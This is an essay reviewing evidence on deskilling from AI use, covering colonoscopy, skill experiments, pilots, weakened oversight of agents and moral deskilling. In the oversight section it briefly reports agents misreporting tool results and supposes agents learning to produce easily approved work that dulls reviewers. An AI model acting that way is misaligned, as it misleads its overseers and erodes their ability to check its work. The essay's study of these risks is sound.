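The reply gives cancer rates of 1.8% without AI and 0.7% with it, but the 31 cancers it reports without AI are only 1.3% of 2,356 patients. The percentages may therefore be shares of the growths that doctors found. If so, the AI group's rate would look low partly because its doctors found more small growths. The counts are easier to compare because the groups were the same size. Doctors found similar numbers of high-grade adenomas, 79 without AI and 72 with it. They found 31 cancers without AI and 16 with it, and chance alone would produce a gap that wide about one time in 25.

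The two colonoscopy studies don't strictly contradict each other. Doctors could have searched less carefully in the first months and adjusted later, or the Polish drop could have had nothing to do with AI. A trial that randomly assigned doctors to long periods with and without AI could settle the matter.

### Experiments on unaided performance

Randomised experiments give clearer evidence of cause, but most last less than an hour. *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (Liu, Christian and colleagues, 2026) reports three such experiments with 1,222 people recruited online. In the first, participants worked through 12 fraction problems, and some had GPT-5 in a sidebar that would give them the answer if they asked. They then lost access to it without warning, and everyone did three more problems alone. The second experiment added a pretest, and the third used reading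 comprehension questions.

| Final problems, without AI | People analysed | Solved, AI group | Solved, control group | Skipped, AI group | Skipped, control group |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fractions | 305 | 57% | 74% | 20% | 11% |
| Fractions with a pretest | 585 | 71% | 77% | 10% | 7% |
| Reading | 168 | 76% | 89% | 8% | 1% |

The first experiment probably exaggerates the effect. It excluded people who solved fewer than 3 of the 12 practice problems, but someone who couldn't do fractions could reach 3 by copying the AI's answers. The pretest removed this flaw, and the gap in problems solved shrank from 17 percentage points to 6. The difference in skipping was then small enough that it could have been due to chance.

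In the second experiment, 61% of the AI group said they had mainly used the AI to get answers. They later solved 65% of the problems alone, compared with 76% for those who had asked for hints and 89% for those who hadn't used the AI. But the control group, which had no access to AI, solved only 77%, so the people who chose not to use it were probably more able or more motivated to begin with. The comparison therefore can't show how much harm asking for answers did. The same problem affects *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development* (2026), a logic-puzzle experiment in which participants who requested AI help did worse once it was gone.

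These results don't show that anyone forgot how to do fractions. Participants had used the AI for only about ten minutes, and some may have stopped trying because they got the same pay whatever they answered. The control group had also practised on a dozen problems that many in the AI group had not worked through. Liu and colleagues tested people immediately and say they don't know whether the effect lasts for hours or days. They cite two longer studies. In one, high school students who practised maths with GPT-4 later did worse without it, though a version designed as a tutor did less harm. In the other, undergraduates showed lasting losses after AI-assisted coursework.

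Never-skilling is easier to study because researchers can choose a skill none of the participants have. Shen and Tamkin (2026), in *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, asked 52 experienced programmers to complete two tasks with Trio, a software library that was new to them. Half had an AI assistant that could write the full solution. Everyone then took a quiz without AI. The AI group averaged 50% and the others 67%, according to a summary by Anthropic, where Tamkin works. The AI group did not complete the tasks significantly faster on average.

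The gap was widest on questions about debugging, the skill that a reviewer of AI-written code most needs. Programmers without AI had run into more errors and had to fix them themselves, which is probably how they learned. From screen recordings, Shen and Tamkin sorted the AI users into six groups:

| How they used the AI | People | Average quiz score |
|---|---|---|
| Had it write the code, then asked questions until they understood it | 2 | 86% |
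| Asked for code and explanations together | 3 | 68% |
| Asked only about concepts and fixed errors themselves | 7 | 65% |
| Had it write everything | 4 | 39% |
| Began with questions, then had it write everything | 4 | 35% |
| Had it fix or check their code repeatedly | 4 | 24% |

The 12 people in the top three rows averaged 69%, about the same as programmers without AI. The groups are tiny and people chose their own approach, so keener learners may have asked more questions. The quiz also came straight after the tasks, and a programmer who used Trio for a month might catch up. Still, the experiment is good evidence that people can finish a job with AI and learn much less than they would have without it.

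*When the Scaffold Stays On* (2026) found a similar split in real practice. It followed 10,419 users of the programming contest site Codeforces from 2018 to 2025. Practice habits that the study associates with AI were linked to slower improvement among most users, but not among those who had qualified for elite competitions that ban AI. The study's explanation is that these competitions select people who use AI alongside practice and screen out those who use it instead of practicing.

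### What pilots forget

Airline pilots have worked with extensive automation for decades. Casner, Geven and colleagues (2014), in *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit*, tested 16 Boeing 747 pilots in a simulator, turning off different automatic systems in turn. The pilots averaged nearly 18,000 flying hours.

Most of the 16 pilots could still fly by hand, keeping to their course and altitude with few serious errors, although only two said they even sometimes practised with all the automatic aids off. They had much more trouble with the thinking that manual flight requires. Without the computer that tracks the route, only one pilot got through an arrival, an approach and an aborted landing without a significant navigation error. Three descended below the minimum safe altitude.

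The researchers also made instruments fail and disabled the warnings that would normally identify the fault. Nearly all the pilots noticed something was wrong, but many didn't deal with it. When the altimeter lagged, 12 of the 16 strayed more than 300 feet from their assigned altitude, including all five who hadn't compared it with the other altimeters. When the airspeed readings became unreliable, 15 flew slowly enough to set off the stall warning, and half the pilots set it off at least four times.

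This matches a 1971 study by Mengelkoch and colleagues, who trained people to fly on instruments and tested them again after four months without practice. Their hand-eye skills held up well, but their memory for procedures deteriorated significantly. Reviewing AI output consists almost entirely of the kind of thinking that faded, such as keeping track of a plan and recognising when something doesn't fit.

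Casner and colleagues had no earlier scores for their 16 pilots, so they inferred the loss of skill from the pilots' training. They also asked the pilots every two minutes or so what they were thinking about. Those whose minds wandered more made more navigation errors, which suggests that following the automation closely helps preserve skill. But pilots who concentrate better may simply navigate better.

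### Does overseeing AI degrade the overseer?

Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, apply Bainbridge's argument to people who supervise AI agents. They argue that "oversight degrades the overseer", meaning that using and supervising agents wears away the abilities that supervision requires. Some of the argument's five premises have much more evidence than others.

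1. *Overseeing an agent takes expertise and sustained attention.* A reviewer has to follow a long plan, know what a good result looks like and foresee side effects. It is hard to see how someone without expertise could do this. But expertise is not enough, since experts are prone to automation bias too.
2. *People who rely on AI do less of the thinking that maintains expertise.* There is direct evidence for this. Shen and Tamkin's recordings show that programmers with AI spent less time actively coding and met fewer errors.
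3. *Abilities that people don't use fade, or never develop.* Experiments directly support the claim about learning, at least in the short term. For experienced professionals who use AI, the main evidence is the disputed colonoscopy study. For people who supervise agents, the premise rests on analogy with pilots and plant operators.
4. *Less able overseers let more bad work through.* This is plausible, but none of the studies here measured a group of overseers losing skill and then catching fewer errors. The closest evidence is the 400 code reviewers who approved more as they gained experience, and they may have lost interest or time rather than ability.
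5. *Developers train agents on these approvals, so agents learn to produce work that is easy to approve.* Tired reviewers would reward confident summaries and plans that are easy to skim, which would make later reviewers less careful still. Mitchell and colleagues present this feedback loop as a possibility, and they don't document a case of it.

Much of the evidence for the thesis also comes from people who had AI do a task for them rather than people who reviewed its work. A reviewer who works out her own answer before reading the agent's is still practising. The stronger Japanese doctors improved during three years of working alongside AI, and Shen and Tamkin's programmers learned well if they asked the AI to explain its code. The evidence therefore supports the narrower claim that people who approve work without thinking it through get little practice at judging it.

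Mitchell and colleagues consider the objection that people will adapt to agents, as they learned how far to trust search engines, and that the effects on their thinking will turn out to be modest. They give three replies:

- Agents are harder to supervise than earlier tools. A search engine returns a page for the user to judge, while an agent asks her to authorise actions in the middle of a long plan.
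- Many people already report that their thinking has got worse and that they struggle to stay attentive. Brain recordings also show reduced connectivity in people who write essays with a language model.
- Agents are improving too fast for people to adapt in time, and some improvements, such as better reasoning, make agents more likely to invent tools or misreport what a tool returned.

The first reply is convincing that the job is difficult, but a difficult job can also build skill. The second is weak, because people are poor judges of their own abilities, and lower brain activity during an easier task doesn't mean anyone has lost the ability to do the harder one. The third is the strongest, because an operator who spent ten years with the same control system had time to learn its faults, whereas a developer may get a new model every few months, with different weaknesses. But newer models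 may make fewer mistakes overall, so a reviewer who adapts slowly won't necessarily allow more harm.

### When losing a skill matters

Losing a skill does no harm if nobody needs it any more. In August 2025, Anthropic (2025) surveyed 132 of its engineers and researchers about working with Claude and found them divided on whether fading coding skills were a problem. One said their software engineering skills were definitely getting worse but "could come back if they ever needed to". Others compared the change to the earlier move to programming languages that manage a computer's memory automatically. Most programmers lost their detailed knowledge of how memory works, but software development continued.

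But programmers have to check Claude's code, whereas they did not have to check the newer languages' memory management line by line. Using Claude well requires the coding skills that may fade from using it too much, which Anthropic calls the "paradox of supervision." One engineer worried more about being unable to use AI safely than about being unable to code alone. An employer can accept the loss of a skill if something else catches the same errors at least as well, as Anthropic's classifier did with dangerous commands. The employer would still need some people who could tell when the classifier was wrong.

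People also need the skill if the AI might stop working and the work can't wait. Catherine Menon of the University of Hertfordshire, who also commented on the Polish study, gives cyber-attacks as an example of what could stop it. A clinic can postpone routine colonoscopies for a week, but an emergency department has to read a head scan within minutes. Bainbridge made the same distinction between plants that can shut down cheaply, where an automatic shutdown is enough, and aircraft in flight, which someone has to keep flying.

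Using AI in only some examinations can be a bigger problem than rare outages. Suppose AI raises adenoma detection by 8 percentage points in examinations that use it, as in the randomised trials, and lowers it by 6 points in those that don't, as in Poland. A hospital would then need to use AI in about 43% of its examinations to find as many adenomas as before. The two figures come from different groups of patients, so the exact threshold means little, but a hospital that buys one AI system for five examination rooms could find fewer adenomas than it did before.

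How much a lost skill matters also depends on how quickly people could get it back. Ong, Merle and colleagues (2026) write in *Flight rules for clinical AI* that skill decay in aviation is predictable and reversible if airlines actively address it, for example by encouraging pilots to fly by hand in easy conditions. In medicine, skill decay is rarely even measured. Britain's screening programme for diabetic eye disease regularly tests the people who grade its images, but most doctors face no such test after qualifying.

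Ong and colleagues consider never-skilling the more fundamental concern for younger doctors. The evidence is mixed here too. Okumura's team cites a 2025 study in which using AI detection during initial training improved the quality of trainees' later colonoscopies. But an experienced doctor whose skills have declined can recover them with practice, while one who never learned has to start from the beginning and needs a teacher who still has the skill. A hospital could stop teaching trainees to read scans without AI and notice no difference for twenty years, because its older radiologists would still catch the AI's mistakes.

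## The argument that delegating ethical reasoning erodes moral capacity

A doctor who lets software decide whether to operate on frail patients may lose moral judgement as well as professional skill. In *Artificial Intelligence, Decision-Making, and Moral Deskilling*, Green defines moral deskilling as becoming less able to make moral decisions through lack of experience and practice. Green credits the idea to the philosopher Shannon Vallor's *Moral Deskilling and Upskilling in a New Machine Age* (2015).

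Vallor first made the argument about soldiers in *The Future of Military Virtue* (2013), which considered what would happen to their judgement about the use of force if autonomous weapons chose the targets. The 2015 paper extended the argument to social media and care robots, and allowed that technology could also improve people's moral skills. Vallor holds that whether a given technology weakens a skill is an empirical question, and that the answer depends on how people use it. The argument therefore describes a risk and doesn't establish that the harm has happened.

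### Practical wisdom

The argument draws on Aristotle's idea of *phronesis*, or practical wisdom, the ability to see what a particular situation calls for and act accordingly. Aristotle held that people acquire virtues much as they learn a craft, by practising. In Vallor's example, a child first tells the truth because an honest adult guides her. With practice she comes to see for herself why honesty is good, and learns whom to tell the truth, when, how, and how much of it. A doctor with bad news needs this kind of judgement, because one patient might want to hear the odds at once and another might want to wait until her daughter arrives.

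Vallor treats moral skill as necessary for virtue but not sufficient. For Aristotle, a virtuous person also reliably chooses good acts for their own sake. A doctor who knows how to break bad news kindly may not bother at the end of a long shift. But without that skill, she would do it badly however much she wanted to do it well.

### The five premises

Vallor doesn't number the steps, but the argument comes to this:

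1. Moral capacity is a skill that people build by practice.
2. People who delegate moral decisions to a machine get less practice.
3. A skill that people don't practise fades, or never forms.
4. Nothing else in their lives makes up for the lost practice.
5. The loss is bad even if the machine decides well.

If the first four claims are true, delegation weakens moral capacity. Whether that matters depends on the fifth. Someone who rejects it could say that once machines were good enough at moral judgement, people losing that skill would be no worse than programmers losing their knowledge of memory management.

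### Whether moral judgement is a skill

The Australian National University's *Moral Skill and Artificial Intelligence*, a research plan led by the philosopher Seth Lazar, raises the objection that people might learn moral judgement by thinking rather than by practising. Behaving well clearly takes practice, but someone might learn to judge correctly from books and arguments, as people learn geometry. If so, a doctor could delegate her decisions and maintain her judgement with an hour's reading a week.

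Lazar's team expects the objection to fail, because judging well requires sensitivity to the morally relevant features of a situation, and people are unlikely to develop that sensitivity without experience. Sliwa (2012), in *In defense of moral testimony*, makes a similar point by comparing moral perception with reading X-rays. A beginner has to see many X-rays before she can tell the white blotches that indicate disease from the ones that don't, and someone may similarly need to meet many cases of unfair treatment before she can recognise the subtle ones. Eric Schwitzgebel and Joshua Rust found that ethics professors on the whole behaved no better than other academics, which also suggests that study isn't enough, though the professors may still judge better than they act.

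The comparison with X-rays also exposes a weakness in the premise. A radiologist who misreads a scan often finds out, because the patient has surgery or comes back with worse symptoms. A doctor who talks a reluctant patient into an operation may never learn that this was wrong, and if the operation succeeds, she may take that as proof that she was right. Practice without correction can make people quicker and more confident without making them better. People do get some correction on moral decisions, from angry relatives, colleagues who object and their own regret, but it is slower and easier to dismiss than a biopsy result.

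Virtue also differs from skill because it requires certain feelings. Howell (2012) observes in *Google Morals, Virtue, and the Asymmetry of Deference* that a tennis champion who would rather be shopping is no less skilful, whereas someone who would rather shop than save a drowning child is not virtuous, even if they carry out the rescue competently. Practice at making decisions might therefore keep a doctor's judgement sharp without making her care about her patients, and a doctor who had stopped making decisions might still care as much as before.

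The premise is most plausible for noticing what matters in a case and for applying shared ideas, such as telling teasing from bullying. It is least plausible for basic principles, since nobody needs years of practice to know that cruelty for fun is wrong.

### What people give up when they delegate

People handed over moral decisions long before computers existed. The law settles many questions about consent, clergy advise believers on marriage and debt, and hospital ethics committees help doctors with disputed cases. If none of this damaged people's moral judgement, delegating to software might not either.

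An ethics committee may see a handful of a hospital's cases each month, and a doctor has to recognise that a case is morally difficult before she refers it. Software can give a recommendation for every patient before she has thought about any of them. Committee members also get better at moral reasoning by working through the cases she refers, which keeps the skill within the hospital, whereas perhaps nobody gets that practice when she refers a case to software.

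Lazar adds in the plan that courts explain their rulings, while many automated systems don't. Lazar imagines a high court that announced only who had won. Lawyers would learn to predict its verdicts instead of thinking through the reasons for them, and legal reasoning would decline. This argument applies less to current language models, which readily give reasons. But Lane and colleagues' experiment with written rationales suggests that giving people reasons doesn't guarantee that they'll think.

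Vallor agrees that machines aren't the only threat. An army can also weaken its officers' judgement with decision trees and legal templates. So older kinds of deference don't refute the premise, because some of them may have done damage too.

How much practice someone loses depends on what she delegates. The case of the frail ninety-year-old illustrates several kinds of deference that Howell distinguishes. If the doctor asks the machine how likely the patient is to survive surgery, she defers on a fact and still makes the moral decision. If she enters her own values, such as prolonging life and respecting patients' wishes, and asks which should prevail here, she lets the machine weigh them. If she asks whether a patient's wishes matter at all, she takes even her values from the machine. The further deference goes in this direction, the more troubling Howell finds it, and the less practice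 the doctor gets.

A doctor or soldier who only approves a machine's decisions still loses the practice of making them. Vallor argues that vetoing a weapon's choices takes a much narrower set of skills than making them, especially if one operator supervises dozens of drones and has a fraction of a second for each veto. To overrule a decision competently, a supervisor should have made many similar decisions herself, with correction from experienced people. Vallor doubts that textbooks or simulators can replace that experience, because a simulated killing lacks the moral gravity of a real one.

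### Whether moral capacity fades

The evidence on non-moral skills is mixed, since the pilots still flew well by hand but lost track of their route. Moral capacity could prove more durable than navigational skill. In the *Nicomachean Ethics*, Aristotle writes that people can forget what they have learned by reasoning but cannot forget practical wisdom. This is a difficulty for an argument that uses his idea of practical wisdom to predict that such wisdom will decline.

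However, Aristotle also says that virtues last because good people exercise them continuously and so have no opportunity to forget them. He wasn't considering someone who stops using them for ten years because a machine has taken over. His text better supports the claim that moral capacity may never form than that it erodes. He observes that young people can become excellent at geometry but not practically wise, because wisdom requires familiarity with particular cases, which takes time. A fifty-year-old doctor who starts using software for moral decisions has thirty years of such cases behind her, while a trainee has almost none.

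Military ethicists disagree about how fragile these virtues are. Güneysu (2026), in *Lethal Autonomous Weapons and the Rise of Violence without Moral Restraints*, expects soldiers to grow slack and military ethics to decline over time as weapons become autonomous, because soldiers normally learn these virtues through repetition on the job. Rebera and Wood (2025) argue that martial virtues remain crucial to ethical decisions in war, and cite the moral performance of drone pilots in Ukraine. But a pilot who decides whom to attack is still practising ethical judgement, so the example is better evidence about fighting from a distance than about delegation. *Autonomous Systems and Moral De-Skilling*, an article in the Journal of Military Ethics, questions whether deskilling is a suitable concept for analysing autonomous weapons.

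### Whether ordinary life supplies enough practice

People who delegate some ethical decisions may still make enough others to maintain their moral capacity. A doctor who never again decides about surgery by herself may still have to divide an inheritance with her brothers, tell a friend an unwelcome truth and decide whether to report a colleague who drinks. Sliwa suggests that people who grew up with many siblings may be more sensitive to unfairness, which is some reason to think that practice in one setting carries over to another.

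Moral skill practised in ordinary life probably carries over to professional work only in part. Vallor points out that compassion and courage require very different things in battle and in civilian life. A kind mother may still not know when to stop treating a dying stranger, because she has never seen what another month in intensive care is like. Ordinary life therefore protects people's general decency better than their professional judgement.

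Delegation could even improve moral capacity by leaving people more time for difficult cases. Lazar's plan suggests that parents could be more involved with their children if robots ordered the groceries and cooked. In a hospital, software might handle decisions for patients whose wishes and prospects all support the same decision, and doctors could use the time saved to talk to the other patients.

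People learn to handle hard cases by dealing with easy ones. Suppose a doctor makes 200 decisions a year about frail patients, and 190 are straightforward. If software takes over those 190, a trainee will need 20 years to make as many decisions as her predecessor made in one. Each of the ten hard cases may teach her more, particularly if a senior colleague discusses it with her, but the hospital would have to use the time the software saves for those discussions rather than for more patients.

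Someone also has to recognise which cases are hard. The ninety-year-old told her daughter she wanted no more surgery, but this may not be in any record, and without it she could look like one of the 190.

Past automation often gave people new skills to master. In a later chapter, *AI and the Automation of Wisdom* (2017), Vallor warns that current economic and political conditions may disrupt this pattern. Machines could become an attractive substitute for human expertise in many jobs at once. If they did, delegation at work and at home would grow together, and people would get less of the practice that ordinary life now supplies.

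### An adviser that is always right

The fifth premise is easiest to test if we rule out bad advice. Howell imagines Google Morals, an app that answers moral questions as readily as a map app gives directions. Suppose its answers are always right and its users know this. The doctor asks whether to operate on the ninety-year-old, the app answers no, and she cancels the operation. The patient gets the right treatment, and the doctor knows it is right, but she may not understand why.

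Alison Hills, a philosopher at Oxford, treats moral understanding as a set of abilities. As Howell sets out her account, someone who understands why an act is wrong can:

- follow another person's explanation and give one in her own words;
- work out from the reasons that the act is wrong;
- reach the right verdict in a similar case where the reasons differ slightly;
- give the right reasons for either verdict.

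Suppose the next patient is also ninety and refused surgery last year, but only because she was nursing her husband, who has since died. A doctor who understood the reasons for the first verdict would see that this refusal may no longer hold, while a doctor who had only followed the app would have to consult it again.

A doctor with a perfect app can easily consult it again, so understanding the reasons for its advice loses much of its practical value. She still needs some understanding to know what to ask, because she won't enter the old refusal unless she wonders whether it matters. She also needs it to explain the decision. If the daughter asks why the hospital cancelled the operation, a doctor who relied on the app can say only that the app advised it, which gives the daughter no reasons to examine or dispute.

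Howell thinks that something would be missing even if the doctor could recite the reasons, because deference tends to leave a belief unconnected to the rest of a person's character. People can learn from an expert that *Aida* is a great opera and still have no wish to hear it. Similarly, someone can learn from an app that suffering is bad and feel nothing when she sees it. Howell also describes a woman with no moral theory, who explains herself poorly but reliably does the right thing and has appropriate feelings. She seems a better person than a man who can derive the consequences of any moral theory but has no moral reactions and looks up all his basic judgements.

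Howell still accepts that people should often defer, because otherwise they may harm someone. He claims that, other things being equal, it would have been better if they had not needed to.

Vallor also values moral skill for its own sake and compares it to craftsmanship. Even if machines made every beautiful and useful object, it would be sad if no person could make one, and Vallor thinks losing moral skill would be far worse. Many people will share this intuition, but it is hard to say how much harm to others it could justify. David Enoch, who defended moral deference in 2014, stressed that people have a duty to reduce their risk of wronging others. Suppose a doctor knows that she makes the right decision for 90 of every 100 frail patients and that software would for 97. If she insists on deciding alone, about seven more patients in every hundred get the wrong treatment for the sake of her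 moral development, and they could reasonably object.

Vallor accepts that fewer civilian deaths would count in favour of autonomous weapons, but denies that this settles the question. That seems right. Losing moral understanding is bad even with a perfect adviser, though not always bad enough to justify refusing the advice. Real advisers are imperfect, which strengthens the case for keeping moral skill. Lazar notes in his plan that AI systems learn from past data and so tend to reproduce past values. A system trained on medical records from the 1950s might have advised doctors to hide cancer diagnoses from patients, and people would have needed their own moral judgement to see that this had to change.

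### Relying on other people's moral judgement

Philosophers debated moral testimony, the practice of believing a moral claim because someone else makes it, before AI advisers became practical. In a 2009 article that Sliwa quotes, Hills argues that adults who can think about moral questions for themselves have strong reasons to do so. Her example is Eleanor, who enjoys meat but has realised that eating it raises moral issues. Instead of thinking about them, Eleanor asks a reliable friend, who says that eating meat is wrong, and she believes it.

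Hills holds that a virtuous person is her own moral compass. Someone who only has access to a compass falls short of that. *Becoming One's Own Moral Compass* connects the phrase with Aristotle's remark that a virtuous person is like a carpenter's rule, a measure of what is true in each situation. *Moral Testimony* (Hills 2013) surveys other explanations of what might be wrong with trusting moral testimony, including damage to one's character.

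Sliwa replies that people often rely on moral testimony and are right to. A couple whose parents are paying for their wedding may ask a friend whether it is fair to request more money from the richer family. The couple have a financial interest in the answer, so the friend's judgement is probably better than theirs. Thinking harder might not help, because they could use it to rationalise what they want.

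Some requests for moral advice do seem disturbing, but Sliwa attributes this to features other than the reliance on advice. In one case, a man phones a friend to ask whether he should save a drowning child at the cost of his new suit. It is alarming that he doesn't know, but given that he doesn't, he ought to ask. Eleanor's mistake is to trust one friend on a question that divides thoughtful people, since another equally reliable friend might have told her the opposite. Similarly, a single AI model's answer to a disputed moral question is weak evidence, even if the model is usually reliable.

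Hills tries to exempt ordinary advice from the criticism by distinguishing it from testimony. Someone who takes advice uses it to guide her own thinking, whereas someone who accepts testimony simply believes what she is told. Sliwa answers that this distinction doesn't match the cases people find troubling. The engaged couple may do best to accept their friend's answer and stop deliberating. Even testimony calls for some scrutiny, since a patient shouldn't simply believe a trusted doctor who recommends cyanide for a headache.

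Yet Sliwa also objects to wholesale delegation. In her example, Maria has lost all confidence in herself and lets her husband make every moral decision for her. Sliwa finds this very troubling because Maria seems to have given up as an agent, and thinks it would be equally bad if Maria let him decide what she wore and ate. Hills and Sliwa disagree about whether an adult should take a friend's word on a moral question, but neither would defend relying on Google Morals the way Maria relies on her husband.

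Other philosophers have taken positions in between. *Testimony and Moral Understanding* (2013), a blog post replying to Hills, grants that testimony gives people knowledge without understanding, but argues that accepting it isn't therefore bad, because ignoring reliable advice wouldn't give them understanding either. Fileva's *Moral Testimony and Collective Moral Governance* (2022) defends a moderate suspicion of moral testimony but argues that all the main explanations for that suspicion fail, including those based on understanding and virtue. Sliwa's *Moral Understanding as Knowing Right from Wrong* argues that Hills defines understanding too narrowly and so can't account for the importance of first-hand experience. If experience matters that much, accepting a piece of advice does little harm, but rarely making moral decisions could do a great deal.

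People can also learn by deferring to others. *What's Wrong with Moral Deference?* describes deference as a necessary part of moral education, and children can't learn without it. Sliwa suggests that a woman who keeps asking a friend whether her emails are rude may learn to recognise rudeness herself, as a junior doctor learns from a supervisor who checks her X-rays. So the effect of advice on moral capacity depends on what the person does with it, and that makes the design of an AI adviser important.

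### Advisers that answer and advisers that ask

In *The Artificial Moral Advisor*, Giubilini and Savulescu (2017) propose software that helps people live up to their own values. The user states her principles or answers questions that let the software infer them. The software then gathers the relevant facts and ranks the options by how well they fit those principles. Someone who cares about animals could learn which eggs to buy without researching farms. A Catholic could choose a version that Catholic experts had helped to program, and a utilitarian could choose one that calculated expected benefits. Basic filters would stop the software from recommending theft or killing.

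The proposal is a modest version of the ideal observer, the philosopher Roderick Firth's imaginary judge who knows all the facts and is impartial, dispassionate and consistent. People lack these qualities, especially when they are in a hurry. Giubilini and Savulescu note that governments have imposed military quarantines for plague but not for tuberculosis or malaria, which cause more illness and death, because sudden outbreaks frighten people more than familiar diseases. An adviser that felt no fear could point out this inconsistency.

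Supporters of ethical-advice software have a good answer to the charge that users would stop thinking. The software's advice would sometimes surprise users, who would then have to reconsider their principles or their intuitions until the two fitted together, a state philosophers call reflective equilibrium. Someone who told the software that she wanted to do as much good as possible might learn that she should give away half her income, an implication she might never have found on her own. She could decide that her old habits were selfish, give away a third instead, or conclude that she wasn't a utilitarian after all.

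Mahmoud Ghanem (2016), in *Should We Take Moral Advice from Our Computers?*, is also optimistic, arguing that people who seek and follow moral advice from others are more likely to be morally engaged. But this correlation doesn't show that advice makes people more engaged, since morally engaged people may be more inclined to seek it.

The adviser is least convincing when values conflict. The doctor values both her patient's life and her patient's wishes, and most of the moral work is determining what each requires of her in this case. Software that weighed the two for her would leave her values unchanged but take over the part that requires practical wisdom. It would also prompt her to reflect only when its advice surprised her. If that happened with one patient in fifty, she could accept the other forty-nine recommendations without thinking.

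Francisco Lara and Jan Deckers proposed a different design in *Artificial Intelligence as a Socratic Assistant for Moral Enhancement* (2020). Their assistant talks with the user about her own judgement instead of applying her values for her. It asks what evidence supports the judgement, what she means by her terms, whether the conclusion follows and whether personal limitations such as bias are affecting her. It can also supply facts and help her work out how to carry out a decision, but she makes the decision.

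Suppose the doctor is inclined to operate out of respect for the patient's dignity. The assistant might ask what dignity means for someone who has refused surgery, and whether she would override the same refusal from a sixty-year-old. To reply, she has to state her reasons and apply them to a similar case, which are two of the abilities in Hills's account of understanding. If the assistant gave her a verdict instead, she would only have to accept or reject it, much as a developer approves or rejects a command.

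| | Google Morals | Artificial moral adviser | Socratic assistant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Source of the values | The app | The user, within the designers' limits | The user, who may revise them as she talks |
| Who reaches the verdict | The app | The software | The user |
| What the user practises | Recognising when to ask | Stating her values, and rethinking them after surprising advice | Giving reasons and testing them |

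An assistant that asks questions can still steer people, because its designers choose the questions and a leading question suggests its answer. In Plato's dialogues, Socrates often brings people to conclusions he seems to have had in mind from the start. Sliwa's point about bias applies here too, because a doctor who wants to operate may become better at defending that wish without becoming any fairer. If she still reaches the wrong decision after ten minutes of good questions, the patient bears the consequences. A reliable answer may be better for a single urgent decision, but the questions should do more for her judgement over a career, provided she keeps using the assistant.

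### Why it may not be a personal choice

Ferdman (2025) argues in *AI deskilling is a structural problem* that people who lose moral capacity are not solely to blame. Users could ask today's chatbots to question them instead of answering, but developing moral capacity takes effort. People who had to resist every convenient tool by willpower alone would need to be "virtuous superheroes", a phrase Ferdman takes from the philosopher Carl Mitcham.

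Ferdman instead looks at what people's surroundings encourage them to do. A *capacity-hostile environment* gives people few prompts to exercise an ability and discourages them from looking for others. Suppose a hospital buys software that makes moral recommendations, then allows doctors four minutes per patient because reading and signing a recommendation takes that long. A doctor who wants to think for herself can do so only by running late every day. She didn't decide to stop deliberating, and trying harder wouldn't give her more time.

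People also learn moral capacity from one another. On Ferdman's account, a mentor teaches both how to do something and why it is worth doing well, and the learner gradually comes to value it too. If the senior doctors all follow the software, a trainee never sees them struggle with a difficult case and has little reason to think the struggle matters. One doctor's decision to delegate therefore affects what her colleagues can learn.

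Ferdman's concern is about assistants that take over planning, advice and everyday decisions all at once. Ferdman accepts that washing machines free people from drudgery, and that nobody loses much by using an AI model as a calendar or an occasional sounding board. Ferdman also distinguishes particular skills, such as basket-weaving, which people can often lose without harm, from the core human capacities they need to flourish.

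That distinction depends on a contested view of the good life. Some people may not want to develop their moral capacity, and it isn't obvious that anyone should redesign their tools to make them do so. The argument is stronger for doctors, judges and soldiers, because other people depend on their judgement whether or not they want to develop it. Ferdman's case is also philosophical, and it cites limited evidence on moral decline in particular.

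Charles Ess, a scholar of digital media ethics, worries most about people who never acquire the virtues. He expects autonomous systems to cause first deskilling and then "no-skilling", a form of never-skilling in which the opportunities and settings for acquiring virtues disappear. Ess describes practical wisdom as self-correcting judgement that people develop by exercising it over time, so someone who has never made her own moral decisions has no earlier judgements to correct.

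Children must defer to adults at first, but good parents gradually stop answering moral questions for them. When a twelve-year-old asks whether to tell the teacher that her friend cheated, a parent may ask what she thinks, then let her decide and live with the result. Ferdman doubts that an AI assistant would withdraw in this way, because its purpose is to give advice whenever someone wants it. Designers could build an assistant that did, with time limits and prompts to talk to other people, but the girl would probably have another one on her phone that told her what to do.

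## Experiments on people who hand moral decisions to AI

The claim that delegation erodes moral capacity is about what happens over years, but most experiments on moral delegation take less than an hour. They have found effects, though not the one the claim predicts. Software that recommends whether to operate on frail patients could affect a doctor in four ways:

| Effect | Example | How a study could detect it |
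|---|---|---|
| Changed verdict | She cancels an operation she would otherwise have approved | Compare decisions made with different advice or none |
| Reduced sense of responsibility | She feels the outcome is less her doing, and may act worse as a result | Ask her, or see how people behave when a machine acts for them |
| Less practice | She works through 10 cases a year by herself instead of 200 | Count the decisions she makes unaided |
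| Lasting loss of ability | Without the software, she overlooks things she would once have noticed | Test her unaided before she starts and long afterwards |

Moral deskilling refers only to a lasting loss of ability, and the other effects can occur without it. Good advice may improve a doctor's verdict. A doctor who feels less responsible may still reason as well as ever when she has to decide alone. Less practice leads to lost ability only if moral capacity fades without use, which is one of the argument's disputed premises.

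### Cheating through a machine

People may behave worse when they act through a machine because they feel less responsible for what it does. *Delegation to Artificial Intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour* (Köbis, Rahwan and colleagues, 2025) tested this with a standard game. Participants saw ten die rolls in private and reported them, earning one cent per point reported. Honest reports pay 35 cents on average, and reporting a 6 every time pays 60.

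The researchers randomly assigned 597 people to report the rolls themselves or to instruct a machine in one of three ways:

| Who reported the rolls | What the participant did | Share who were honest |
|---|---|---|
| The participant | Reported each roll | 95% |
| A machine following rules | Specified what to report for each of the six possible rolls | About 75% |
| A machine trained on examples | Chose between honest, partly inflated and always-6 example data | About 50% |
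| A machine given a goal | Set a dial between "maximize accuracy" and "maximize profit" | About 15% |

A second experiment, with 801 people, let participants choose whether to delegate. About half did, and their honesty rates were much the same.

Someone who writes a rule that turns a 1 into a 6 has to state the lie explicitly, while someone who turns a dial towards profit can leave the machine to determine how to get it. Only one of the dial's seven settings was for accuracy alone, so some people may have wanted a compromise without thinking of it as cheating. But the main results held when the researchers compared the reported numbers instead of classifying people as honest or dishonest.

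The dial was assigned at random, so the groups should have been equally good at moral reasoning. The gap between 95% and 15% therefore can't reflect lost ability. It probably reflects a weaker sense of responsibility, but that is an inference from behaviour. Köbis and colleagues also asked participants about their moral emotions and found no clear pattern.

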